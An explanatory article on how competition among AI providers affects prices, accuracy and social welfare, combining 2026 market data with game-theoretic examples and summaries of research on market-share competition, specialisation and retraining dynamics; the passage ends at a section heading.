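# How competition among AI providers shapes model behaviour and social welfare

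## Who competes to provide AI models, and what counts as a good outcome?

AI providers, the companies that train artificial intelligence models, compete for users, revenue and technical leadership. Most of this competition now concerns large language models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which read and write text and computer code. Competition affects the price of these models, how accurate they are and for whom, whether their advice is honest or merely pleasing, how long their makers test them, and how fast the industry moves towards more powerful systems.

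The usual argument for competition is that a company that serves its customers badly will lose them. This is only partly true of AI providers, and economists and computer scientists have built formal models to find out where it holds. Most of these formal models compare what companies do when each pursues its own interest with what would be best for users, or for everyone.

### Providers, deployers and users

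A provider is a company or group that trains a model and offers it to others. A deployer builds a product on a provider's model, as the makers of the code editor Cursor do. Users are the people and firms who choose among these services. One company can be both a provider and a deployer, as OpenAI is by training GPT and running ChatGPT on it.

Providers have the most to decide. They choose which model to train (large or small, better at code or at conversation), what to charge, how much effort to put into safety, and when to release. When they compete to build the most capable system, they are usually called developers. Deployers choose a model to build on, and users choose a service or go without. A provider can change a price overnight but needs months to train a new model, so economists often assume that companies choose their models first and their prices afterwards.

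*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of company between model makers and their customers. Inference providers run trained models on large computer clusters and sell the output by the token, a unit of text roughly the length of a short word. Aggregators such as OpenRouter offer hundreds of models through a single connection. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so any firm with enough chips can download the model and sell its output. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights private, so other sellers need a contract. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models each had at least ten inference providers, while only Google offered Gemini.

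### The market in 2026

The number of models on sale has grown quickly. Demirer and colleagues counted 253 models on OpenRouter in January 2025 and 651 in December, while the number of organisations that had trained them rose from 43 to 85. The number of inference providers rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. These are running totals that include models no longer available, and they make the top of the market look more crowded than it is. Of the 85 organisations, 75 made open models, and the number with closed models had stayed at ten since April.

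*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an association of mostly rich countries, reports a similar pattern in other data. The number of developers of language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. Perhaps more telling, the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years. The brief still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, meaning a few firms dominate it, because entering it is so expensive.

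Anthropic and OpenAI lead in revenue. Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion that month (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). Anthropic's lead may be smaller than it looks. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic reports revenue gross while its peers report it net, which inflates its figure by comparison. The growth is less in doubt. The two companies' combined run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to You and Bye (*An update on AI's most important number*, 2026).

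Business customers divide more evenly between OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp, a company that tracks its clients' spending, publishes the share of them that pay each AI provider. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, whose share had risen by 2.2 points in a month. Only 56.8% paid for any AI. The Anthropic and OpenAI shares add up to 85.4%, which exceeds that total by 28.6 points, so at least 28.6% of Ramp's clients must have paid both companies. That is about half of those that bought any AI. Ramp's clients are American businesses and may not resemble firms in general, and 1% of them account for 80% of the group's spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

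A firm can pay two AI providers while relying mostly on one. Demirer and colleagues examined firms that use models through Microsoft's Azure cloud and found that the share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still gave over 90% of their usage to one model, so they seem to be experimenting with other models more than dividing work among them. Because the Azure customers mostly used OpenAI's models, these figures provide little evidence about the use of multiple providers.

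Switching between AI models is easy in principle. Woolf (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that a programmer can try a rival's model by changing a setting or one line of text, and concludes that models have become close to a commodity. Users' behaviour in 2025 only partly fits that description. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, nearly all of its early use on OpenRouter replaced use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and hardly any replaced use of OpenAI's or Google's models. Yet Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in the year. The OECD expects switching to become harder as firms build AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, deeper into their computer systems.

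The rivalry is clearest in prices. In 2025, closed models rarely changed price once they were on sale. Demirer and colleagues found price changes in 1.8% of weekly observations for closed models, compared with 5.5% for open models. That changed in the summer of 2026. The table lists the main price cuts from Woolf's record, in dollars per million tokens, first for text the model reads and then for text it writes. A "cache read" is the much lower charge for rereading earlier parts of a conversation.

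| Date in 2026 | Provider | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna falls from $1 / $6 to $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 21 August | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol falls from $5 / $30 to $4 / $20 for three months |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Fable 5.1 keeps Fable 5's $10 / $50, but cache reads fall from $1 to $0.25 |
| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol arrives at $2 / $10 |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Opus 5.5 arrives at $4 / $20, against $5 / $25 for Opus 5 |
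| 29 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol keeps $2 / $10, but cache reads fall from $0.20 to $0.10 |

Cache prices largely determine the cost of running a coding agent, because the agent rereads the whole conversation at every step and cache reads make up 96% to 99% of its token costs. Anthropic's cut to cache prices on 1 September therefore reduced the cost of running such an agent by roughly 70% to 75%.

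Woolf reads the sequence as tit for tat, and the timing is consistent with that. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the releases of 22 September came within hours of each other. But rivalry between the two companies is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 takes less computing power to run than its predecessor, so part of the price cut may reflect lower costs. Competition from open models may also have contributed. The Chinese company DeepSeek had put a small one on sale in April at $0.14 / $0.28, and OpenAI's own comparison of cost and quality implied that Luna, at its old price, would have been worse value than another DeepSeek model. The OECD notes that the cost of using AI can rise even as the price per token falls, because agents use far more tokens per task than a simple question does.

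How much pressure open models exert depends on how far behind they are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. Both measures leave out unreleased models, so the closed laboratories' true lead is probably longer.

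Open models also cost 87% less than closed models with equal benchmark scores in late 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, but they supplied only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter that December. Either the benchmarks miss something that users value, or users distrust open models for reasons such as privacy and weak customer support. The discount is smaller near the top. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model of September trails the closed leader by three index points at 60% of the price. A closed provider therefore has a few months before anyone else can sell the same capability cheaply, which is one reason release dates matter so much to it.

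### Best responses and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, their options, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The payoff represents whatever the player cares about. For companies this is usually profit, but it can include other goals. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose.

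Suppose two providers, A and B, have equally good models. There are 10 million users, each of whom wants one subscription and values it at $30 a month. Serving a user costs $5 a month, and each provider can charge either $20 or $15. If their prices are equal, they split the users evenly. If one is cheaper, it gets 8 million users, and the other 2 million do not switch. If both charge $20, each earns $15 on each of its 5 million users, or $75 million a month. The table shows profits for the other cases, calculated in the same way, in millions of dollars a month, with A's profit first.

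| | B charges $20 | B charges $15 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $20** | 75, 75 | 30, 80 |
| **A charges $15** | 80, 30 | 50, 50 |

A competitor's best response is the choice that serves it best, given the choices of all the others. If B charges $20, A earns 75 by charging $20 and 80 by charging $15, so A's best response is $15. If B charges $15, A earns 30 by charging $20 and 50 by charging $15, so its best response is again $15. B's best response is also $15 in both cases.

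A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice. The only one here is for both providers to charge $15 and earn 50 each. They would each earn 75 if both charged $20, but a provider that raises its price alone drops from 50 to 30. An equilibrium is therefore not necessarily good for the competitors.

Other games have several equilibria, and some have none unless the players choose at random. The table also assumes that the companies choose only once. Real providers make new choices every few weeks, and the fear that rivals will retaliate can keep prices up.

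### Four standards of comparison

The two providers have reason to regret the equilibrium at $15, but their customers don't. Judging competition therefore requires a standard to compare it with, and four are in common use.

One benchmark is a single provider that serves everybody. Another is the joint-profit benchmark, the choices that competitors would make if they maximised their combined profit. Both give a price of $20 in the example, but they can give different results when the models differ, because a single company might train only one model, while two companies that pooled their profits would keep both. User welfare is how well users do after each has chosen among the available models. Social welfare is user welfare plus profits, minus harm to people outside the transaction. Papers that count only users measure user welfare, whatever the measure is called.

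The following example shows how far the standards can disagree. The price stays at $20, and each provider chooses between testing a new model fully and releasing it early. A provider that releases early while its rival is still testing gets 8 million of the users, as the cheaper provider did before. Faults in the untested model cost its provider $5 per user in repairs and support, so its profit per user falls from $15 to $10, as it did with the price cut. The payoff table is therefore unchanged, and in equilibrium both providers release early. This time, however, users do not receive the $5. The faults also cost each user $4, which they could not foresee, and cost outsiders, such as the targets of a fraud that the model helped to write, $2 for every user.

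| Outcome, in millions of dollars a month | Joint profit | User welfare | Harm to outsiders | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $20 and test fully | 150 | 100 | 0 | 250 |
| Both charge $15 and test fully | 100 | 150 | 0 | 250 |
| Both charge $20 and release early | 100 | 60 | 20 | 140 |

The price war and the early release reduce the companies' joint profit by the same amount, but users gain $50 million from the price war and lose $40 million from the early release. A single provider would keep the price at $20 and test fully because it would have no rival to take its customers. Whether users should want a second provider therefore depends on what the two would compete over. The price war makes no difference to society as a whole because it only moves money from the companies to their customers, while the early release destroys $110 million of value.

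Social welfare ties at 250 because the example holds the number of users fixed. If another million people valued a subscription at $18, they would subscribe at $15 but not at $20, and the lower price would raise social welfare to 263. The example also leaves out the cost of training, which two providers would each pay, and any benefit of having a model sooner. If that benefit were large enough, it could reverse the conclusion about early release.

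The equilibrium can differ from the outcome that is best for social welfare for three general reasons, and all three apply to the early release. First, the $20 million that falls on outsiders is an externality, a cost or benefit of a company's choice that falls on others and that the company does not count. Second, users cannot observe quality before they choose, so the company bears no penalty for the $4 that each user loses. Third, a company's gains may come at its rival's expense. When one provider releases early while the other is still testing, the early releaser earns $5 million more than before and the other earns $45 million less.

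## Does competing for users produce accurate predictions?

A provider can attract users by cutting its price or giving better answers. A price cut helps users almost by definition. Competing on accuracy helps them less reliably, because no model is right for everyone, and choosing a model also means choosing which users get wrong answers. Most of the theory concerns tasks simpler than a chatbot's, such as predicting a price or answering yes or no. It applies to language models to the extent that their answers are right or wrong for a particular user.

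### Competing for market share

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Regression Equilibrium*, imagine property experts who publish predictions of what flats will sell for. Each owner has a tolerance, the largest error they would accept. After a flat sells, its owner picks at random among the experts whose predictions were within that tolerance, or picks nobody if none were. Each expert chooses a prediction method, and her payoff is the fraction of owners who pick her.

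Ordinary regression, the textbook method, can do badly in this game. It fits the line with the smallest sum of squared errors, so it mainly avoids large misses. But an expert whose prediction falls outside an owner's tolerance loses that owner, however small the miss. In one illustration, the least-squares line satisfies 20% of owners, while a line that ignores the upward trend in the data satisfies 60%. An expert competing for owners may do best to accept large errors for some in order to come close enough for others.

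This game always has an equilibrium when the experts play it on a fixed sample of owners. We can show this by giving each owner a score: 0 if no expert satisfies them, 1 if one does, 1 + 1/2 if two do, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 if three do, and so on. An expert who becomes the third to satisfy an owner wins that owner a third of the time, and the owner's score rises by a third. Any change of method that raises an expert's market share therefore raises the average score by the same amount. The average score has a maximum, so experts who take turns improving their methods must eventually stop, and they stop at a Nash equilibrium.

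Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz simulated two experts who could predict only with straight lines. The experts settled on different lines even when the data came from a single straight-line trend. As the tolerance narrowed, fewer owners could choose between two acceptable predictions, and at the narrowest tolerance roughly half had no acceptable prediction.

The result depends on how owners choose. If each owner goes to whichever expert came closest, however far off, there may be no equilibrium. In one example, whatever straight lines two experts choose, one of them can win almost two thirds of the owners by switching to another line. The example depends on data that straight lines fit very poorly, and an equilibrium does exist if every expert can predict every price correctly.

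### What a provider gains from being different

Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, play the same game with answers that are simply right or wrong. When two providers compete, A wins every user for whom only A is right and half of those for whom both are right. The users for whom both are right are A's accuracy minus the cases that only A gets right, so

A's market share = ½ × (A's accuracy + the share of cases that only A gets right).

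Cases that only A gets right count twice, because they are also part of A's accuracy. A provider can therefore gain by being right more often or by being right where its rival is wrong.

Suppose two models are available to both providers. The stronger model is right for 80% of users and the weaker for 75%. Both models are right for 68% of users, only the stronger for 12%, only the weaker for 7%, and neither for 13%.

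| Models in use | A's share | B's share | Users served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both providers use the stronger | 0.40 | 0.40 | 80% |
| A uses the stronger, B the weaker | 0.46 | 0.41 | 87% |
| Both providers use the weaker | 0.375 | 0.375 | 75% |

If A uses the more accurate model, B gets a share of 0.40 by using the same model and 0.41 by using the less accurate one. A has no reason to change either, since switching to the less accurate model would cut its share from 0.46 to 0.375. In equilibrium, the two providers therefore use different models. Together they serve an additional 7% of all users, whom two copies of the more accurate model would have failed.

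Two providers choose different models when the gap in accuracy between the models is at most a third of the share of users for whom exactly one model is right. In the example, the gap is 0.05 and the limit is 0.19/3, or about 0.063. B therefore gains by switching from the stronger model to the weaker one. It loses its half of the 12% of users whom only the stronger model serves, which is 6%, but gets all of the 7% whom only the weaker model serves.

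The same calculation shows where competition falls short. Suppose the weaker model is the only correct one for 5% of users instead of 7%, so its accuracy is 73%. B would get a market share of 0.39 with it and 0.40 by copying A, so B copies. Users would prefer B to use the weaker model, because the two different models would serve 85% of them and two copies serve 80%. Using the weaker model would lower B's market share by one point and raise A's by six, but B has no reason to count A's gain. Each served user belongs to exactly one provider, so total market share equals the fraction of users served. Two providers that pooled their profits would therefore keep both models, which is also what users want.

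Einav and Rosenfeld also show that neither of two providers can hold more than two thirds of the served market if both can train the same kinds of model. A provider's share is never larger than its accuracy, and a rival that copied its model would win a share equal to half that accuracy. If one provider had more than twice the other's share, the smaller one would therefore gain by copying. The bound depends on rivals being able to copy the leader's model, so it applies poorly when they need months to catch up.

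### Experiments with real records

A provider can train for market share using ordinary methods, changing only the weight of each example. An example that k rivals already get right receives a weight of 1/(1 + k), which is the chance of winning that user. Einav and Rosenfeld tried this on two sets of American criminal records, predicting rearrest or violent rearrest, and on census records, predicting whether someone earns over $50,000. All providers started from the same model, the most accurate one, and then retrained in turn. They had more or less stopped changing after at most two rounds. The table shows how much the fraction of users served rose from that starting point.

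| Task | 2 providers, linear models | 6 providers, linear models | 6 providers, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest | +28.2% | +50.2% | +49.1% |
| Violent rearrest | +51.5% | +64.2% | +51.6% |
| Income | +17.3% | +23.2% | +3.5% |

On the rearrest records, two providers with linear models ended up serving 85% of users, up from about 66% at the start. Three served 95%, and five served everybody. On the income records, the gain nearly vanished with boosted trees, a more flexible kind of model, because the starting model was already right for most people.

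These figures measure how often at least one provider gives a user the right answer, not how accurate each provider is. Each task has only two possible answers, so a provider that always said yes and another that always said no would together serve 100% of users without using any information about them. In one run with three providers, the provider that retrained first took the largest market share, 36%, with a model that was right less than half the time. It was the only correct provider for 28.5% of users, while the other two were mostly right about the same users. The records are also an odd stand-in for a market, since people do not choose who predicts whether they will be arrested again.

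Better data did not always increase a provider's market share. With two providers, the one that retrained second ended with a market share about 12% lower when it used all 21 facts about each person than when it used nine, as its rival did. More data could also leave some users unserved. Two providers served everyone when they trained on only two facts about each person, but only 84% when they trained on all the facts.

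### How better information can leave users worse off

Suppose three providers answer requests for code that uses a certain software library. Of the programmers who ask, 60% have the new version of the library and 40% have the old one. Code for one version fails on the other, and the request does not reveal which version the programmer has. The numbers come from *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023). The best a single model can do is always write for the new version, which fails for 40% of programmers. The Bayes risk, the lowest error rate any single model could reach with the information available, is therefore 0.4.

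If all three providers write code for the new version, each gets a third of the users. A provider that switches to the old version gets all of the 40% who use it, which is more than a third. The other two split the remaining 60%, and neither gains by switching too, because its share would fall from 30% to 20%. Every programmer can now find code that works, so users' loss, the fraction who end up with a wrong answer, is zero.

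Suppose the providers now learn whether each programmer works at a large or a small firm, with half at each. At large firms 40% of programmers have the new version, and at small firms 80% do. The Bayes risk falls to 0.3, the average of 0.4 and 0.2. For large firms the providers split as before, and everyone finds working code. At small firms, a provider that alone wrote for the old version would win only 20% of programmers, less than the third it gets when all three write for the new version. All three therefore write for the new version, and the 20% of programmers at small firms who have the old one find no working code. They are a tenth of all users, so better information has raised users' loss from 0 to 0.1.

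Suppose *m* providers cannot tell the users in a group apart, and a fraction *a* of the group needs the less common of two answers. If every provider gives the common answer, each gets 1/*m* of the group. A provider that switches to the less common answer gets *a*, so it gains users by switching if *a* is greater than 1/*m*. Minorities above this threshold therefore get an answer that suits them, while those below it do not. Users' loss is the total size of the minorities below the threshold.

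Better information can hurt users by dividing them into groups with smaller minorities. When a minority shrinks below 1/m, where m is the number of providers, its members lose the provider that had specialised in them. After that, better information helps again because it leaves fewer people in the minority. Users' loss is always below 1/m and never above the Bayes risk, so by this measure users are never worse off with competing providers than with one provider offering a single model. With ten providers, no more than a tenth of users can go without a correct answer.

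Language models usually choose among more than two possible answers. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that if an answer is right for more than 1/m of a group, some provider will still offer it. But a large fraction of a group can have rare needs, each shared by too few members to pass this threshold.

### Reputation and image recognition

The 1/m rule assumes that equally good providers are equally popular. Jagadeesan and colleagues also study two providers with different reputations. For example, a well-known provider might win 70% of the users for whom the two are equally good, and a lesser-known one 30%. If the less common answer is correct for more than 30% of users, the lesser-known provider gains by giving it. But the well-known provider then gains by copying it, since it wins most ties, so no fixed pair of choices is an equilibrium. In equilibrium, both choose at random and sometimes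 give the same wrong answer.

With these reputations, the average loss is about 2% when the minority is 31%, and 29% when the minority is 29%. Two providers with equal reputations would both give the common answer in either case. However, the result is less robust with two providers than with several. When Jagadeesan and colleagues instead varied how noisy the information was or how many facts it contained, better information always helped the users of two providers with unequal reputations.

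Jagadeesan and colleagues also ran the contest on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using 50,000 images to represent users. Each of five older image-recognition networks turned every photograph into a list of between 512 and 4,096 numbers. Three, four, five, six or eight providers then trained simple linear models on those numbers. The contests for the five networks differed only in the quality of the information, which the researchers measured by the lowest error a single linear model could reach.

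The first task was to separate cats, deer, dogs and frogs from everything else. With three providers, users did better when the information came from a network called VGG16 than when it came from AlexNet, although a single provider would have made substantially more errors with VGG16. With five or eight providers, users did better with AlexNet than with ResNet50, even though ResNet50 had the lower single-provider error. With three or four providers, they did better with ResNet50. When the task was to sort the images into all ten categories, users did better with ResNet18 than with VGG16 for every number of providers, again despite ResNet18's higher single-provider error. So the reversal does not depend on the simple derivation's assumption that providers can choose any answer for any group. The cases where it occurs seem to depend on details that would be hard to predict.

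### Do badly served users leave?

Einav and Rosenfeld find that two competing providers usually choose different models. Under the 1/m rule, two equally popular providers would never give different answers, because a minority cannot be larger than half. The papers disagree partly because they allow different models. A simpler reason is that Einav and Rosenfeld assume a user whom no provider serves well chooses no one, while Jagadeesan and colleagues assume the user picks a provider anyway.

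If every provider gives the common answer and the badly served users leave, the m providers share the remaining fraction 1 − *a*, so each gets (1 − *a*)/m. A provider that switches still gets *a*, so it gains by switching if *a* > (1 − *a*)/m, which simplifies to *a* > 1/(m + 1). The threshold falls from a half to a third with two providers, and from a third to a quarter with three.

Einav and Rosenfeld's own results also contain the figure of one third. They analyse two providers that each say yes to every user whose score is above a cut-off. Under standard conditions, one provider lowers its cut-off to the score at which users who need a no are twice as common as those who need a yes. The other raises its cut-off to the score at which users who need a yes are twice as common. At each cut-off, the minority therefore makes up a third of the users with that score.

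When users stay even if badly served, copying is rewarded, because a provider that gives the same answer as everyone else keeps part of the minority it fails. If a fraction *e* of badly served users leave, the threshold is 1/(m + *e*), between the thresholds for the two cases. The real fraction is probably neither 0 nor 1. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) considers users who, when a language model fails them, may try again, give up on the task or, at worst, cancel their subscription. A subscriber who gets one bad answer will often stay, but many of Ramp's clients pay for no AI at all, whatever their reasons, so going without is a real option.

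Exit does not remove the paradox. In the library example, the threshold for three providers would be a quarter. The 40% minority is still above it and the 20% minority is still below it, so the loss again rises from 0 to 0.1.

The two papers' findings about competition are also compatible. Einav and Rosenfeld mainly compare several providers that all use the same model with several that have adapted to each other, holding the information fixed. Jagadeesan and colleagues hold the number of providers fixed and vary the information. Both find that rivals may cover more users than any single model could, and that this advantage can shrink as the information improves. In both games, users would be best off if every minority, however small, had a provider serving it, but competition achieves this only for minorities above the threshold.

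### Bias, variance and buying more than one model

When predictions are numerical, the size and kind of error both matter. Bias is a model's tendency to miss in the same direction each time. Variance is how much its predictions change depending on which sample of data it was trained on. Expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, plus noise that no model could predict. A provider with no competitors that wants to minimise this error cares only about the sum of squared bias and variance.

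*Bias-Variance Games* (Feng, Gradwohl and colleagues, 2019) shows that competing firms care how their prediction error is split between bias and variance. In its game, two firms each predict what a customer wants. The firm with the closer prediction wins the customer and earns 1 minus its squared error, while the other earns nothing. If errors follow a normal distribution and the total expected error is fixed at 1, each firm does best with no bias and all variance, whatever its rival does. A firm whose predictions scatter will sometimes land very close and win. When its prediction lands far away, its rival usually wins the customer, and the firm earns nothing however large its error.

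For the same reason, a firm can hurt itself by reducing its error. Suppose its rival is almost always exactly right, while the firm's own predictions are biased but scattered enough to be exactly right occasionally. If it removes the scatter and keeps the bias, its total error falls, but it now misses every time and hardly ever wins.

Feng and colleagues tested the preference for variance on 20,640 observations of California house prices from the 1990 census. Two firms each trained on a random half of the training data and chose how strongly to apply a penalty that lowers variance and adds bias. Both firms earned more with a weaker penalty, and the advantage was larger when the rival used a strong one. In calculations, the preference for variance held with several bell-shaped error distributions, but not when errors were uniformly distributed.

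The effect on users depends on what they can observe. Two firms that both miss by exactly 1 in the same direction each have an expected squared error of 1, as do two firms whose errors are unbiased, independent and normal with variance 1. In the biased pair, users get an error of 1 whichever firm they choose. In the unbiased pair, a user who always ends up with the closer prediction has an expected squared error of 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. A user who cannot tell which prediction is closer gets 1 by picking at random, or 0.5 by averaging the two.

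*Markets for Models* (Dasaratha, Ortner and Zhu, 2025) studies buyers who do this. The buyer knows what methods firms use but not which firm is right in a given case, and can buy several models and take a weighted average. If extra models are worth less the more the buyer already has, then when several firms enter, each can charge what its model adds to the others. With the unbiased pair above, adding the second model lowers the error from 1 to 0.5, so each firm can charge what a 0.5 reduction in error is worth to the buyer. If neither model had any variance, the second would add nothing and neither firm could charge anything.

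Buyers in this market need more than one model, so firms profit from variance. Paying firms for the value their models add can support an efficient choice of models when firms choose at the same time, although inefficient equilibria can also exist. The results are worse when one firm moves first, because it may deliberately choose a model with too much bias. This can reduce the value a rival's model would add and so keep the rival out. The buyer is then left with a single model that is worse than the one a monopolist with no threat of entry would have chosen.

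Many businesses already pay two providers and so could combine their models, but they don't necessarily compare the models' answers.

### Can users tell who is right?

The favourable results about differentiation depend on users ending up with a provider that is right for them. In the example with accuracies of 80% and 75%, exactly one of the two models is right for 19% of users. If these users chose at random, 77.5% of all users would get a correct prediction, compared with 80% if everyone used the stronger model. Always choosing the stronger model is correct in 12 of every 19 such cases, or about 63%, so users must choose correctly more often than that to do better than 80%. Differentiation therefore helps only if users know something about their own case beyond which model is better on average.

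The paradox about better information requires users to be even better at choosing correct providers. Jagadeesan and colleagues allow for mistakes by giving each incorrect provider some chance of attracting a user. Suppose, in the library example without information about firms, that a correct provider is four times as likely to attract a given user as an incorrect one. If only one provider writes for the old version, it wins two thirds of the 40% of users who have that version and one ninth of the others. In total it wins exactly one third of users, the same share it had before switching.

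If the ratio is below four, all three providers write for the most common version, and learning about firm size lowers users' loss from 0.4 to 0.3. Just above four, the loss is about 0.2 with or without the information. Information hurts users only at higher ratios. Jagadeesan and colleagues' simulations use ratios well inside that range. In their tests on artificial data, a provider that is certainly right is about 28 times as likely to attract a user as one that is certainly wrong. In the photograph experiments, the ratio is about 22,000. These simulations show that the result holds when users make small mistakes, but they do not test it on users who are often unsure.

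Jagadeesan and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that users can try several providers and see which suits them. Einav and Rosenfeld treat it as a simplification of what happens over time, through reputation or through users later finding out which predictions were right. Both arguments are reasonable when a user's needs are stable. A programmer can run the code at once to check it, and one who has an old version of a library today will probably have it tomorrow. The arguments are also reasonable for someone with settled tastes in films, but they are much weaker for a person with a single medical question, who may never find out which answer was right and whose next question may be unrelated.

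Such a person has to rely on a provider's general reputation. If everyone chose by average accuracy, providers would compete to raise it, and the usual argument for competition would hold. Both providers in the two-model example would use the stronger model and serve 80% of users. In the library example, users' loss would equal the Bayes risk, and any improvement in information would benefit them. But no provider would have a reason to serve even a large minority when giving the majority's answer raises its average accuracy more.

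### Extensions to language models

Recent work on language models still has providers compete for users but usually changes how users choose. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) applies the market-share game to generative models and again finds that self-interested providers do not necessarily produce the best outcome for users. Other papers assume that users compare averages instead of knowing which answer is right, or that a platform chooses for them.

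*Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) assumes that users compare average accuracy and price on a given task. Providers decide how much computing power a model spends on each answer. In the paper's introductory example, prices are 25% above cost, and a user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. One provider offers better value than its rival at either a low or a high compute setting, so it wins the user with either. It chooses the high setting because the 25% markup earns more profit when the cost is higher, even though social welfare is lower.

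Suppose the high setting adds two points of accuracy and raises the provider's cost by $0.06. The user gains accuracy worth $0.04 but pays $0.075 more, a net loss of $0.035. The provider earns an extra $0.015, so together they lose $0.02. Competition on average accuracy can thus produce accuracy that costs more than it is worth if the rival is too weak to attract users who would prefer a cheaper answer.

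A platform that sends each query to a suitable model could spare users from comparing models themselves. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) studies providers that bid to serve a user's queries when both costs and quality vary with the task. With high probability, the platform learns to send all but a vanishing fraction of queries to the cheapest provider that meets the quality requirement. That provider's average profit margin approaches the difference between its cost and that of the next cheapest qualified provider. This solves only part of the problem, because a platform can learn which model is best at writing code without learning which version of a library a particular programmer has.

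*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies competition for individual queries. Each model submits a sealed bid no higher than the value it places on the query, and the highest bidder answers and pays its bid. The paper tests this design with language models on the EmbedLLM dataset and compares the resulting welfare with that of the best possible allocation. Because such an auction can have several equilibria, the paper computes a typical one and one chosen to be bad for welfare, in which every bidder still gets at least 95% of the surplus it could have earned. Users no longer need to know which model is right for them, but the auction works well only if the bids reflect which model would answer best.

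## What happens when users' choices decide what each provider learns from?

The market-share game treats the data each provider learns from as fixed. In practice, a provider often trains its next model on what its users asked and how the answers turned out, and the new model then changes who chooses that provider. A company whose first users happen to be lawyers can end up with a model for lawyers without planning to.

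### Two providers and two groups

In the earlier library example, 60% of programmers have the new version and 40% have the old one. There are now two providers, and each writes code for whichever version most of its current users have. After each round of training, half of the programmers whose code fails move to the other provider if its code would work for them, and everyone else stays.

Suppose A starts with 70% of the new-version programmers and B with 70% of the old-version ones. The table gives each provider's users as percentages of all programmers.

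| Round | A's users, new / old | B's users, new / old | Programmers with working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 / 12 | 18 / 28 | 70% |
| 2 | 51 / 6 | 9 / 34 | 85% |
| 3 | 55.5 / 3 | 4.5 / 37 | 92.5% |
| 4 | 57.75 / 1.5 | 2.25 / 38.5 | 96.25% |

The providers specialise, and nearly everyone ends up with working code. B specialises only because it trains on the users it has, and it ends up with about 40% of the market. If users split evenly between equally good providers, B could get 50% by copying A, so a provider that planned for market share would not have specialised here.

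Suppose instead that the two providers start out more alike. Of every 100 programmers, A has 33 new-version and 18 old-version programmers, and B has 27 and 22. Both providers write for the new version. The old-version programmers gain nothing by switching, so they stay, and the data and models do not change. In every later round, 40% of programmers have no working code. If B had started with 24 new-version and 25 old-version programmers, it would have written for the old version, and the market would have split as before.

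### When the groups sort themselves

*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies models that can change gradually. Each group of users divides its time among providers. In one version, the group updates this split by multiplying each provider's share by exp(−γ × that provider's average error for the group), where γ sets how fast users move, and then rescaling the shares to add up to one. Each provider then reduces its average error on its current users, either by a small adjustment or by retraining completely.

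Total error never rises, because it falls both when users shift towards a more accurate provider and when a provider fits its current users better. Dean and colleagues prove that in a stable outcome each group uses a single provider, except in the fragile case where several providers have the best possible model for that group. Two identical providers with the same mix of users can also be in equilibrium, but any slight difference between them grows. The deadlock in the library example persists despite small differences only because each provider must choose one version or the other.

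They also simulated the process with Californian census records, predicting commuting times for six racial groups, each making up between 1.2% and 61% of the population. Three providers started with roughly a third of each group, and each group ended up using only one provider.

A stable outcome can still be a bad one. In a simple case of one of the same paper's examples, two groups of 3 million users want answers of 0 and 1, a group of 1 million wants 4, and each user's loss is the squared distance from the answer they want. The best arrangement has one provider answer 0.5 for the two large groups and the other answer 4, for a total loss of 1.5 million. But suppose one provider starts with only the first group and the other starts with the remaining two. The first provider answers 0. The second answers 1.75, which is much closer to what its larger group wants than to what the small group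 wants, and the total loss is 6.75 million. No user gains by switching, because the first group already gets the answer it wants and the other two groups are both closer to 1.75 than to 0.

### Experiments with one user at a time

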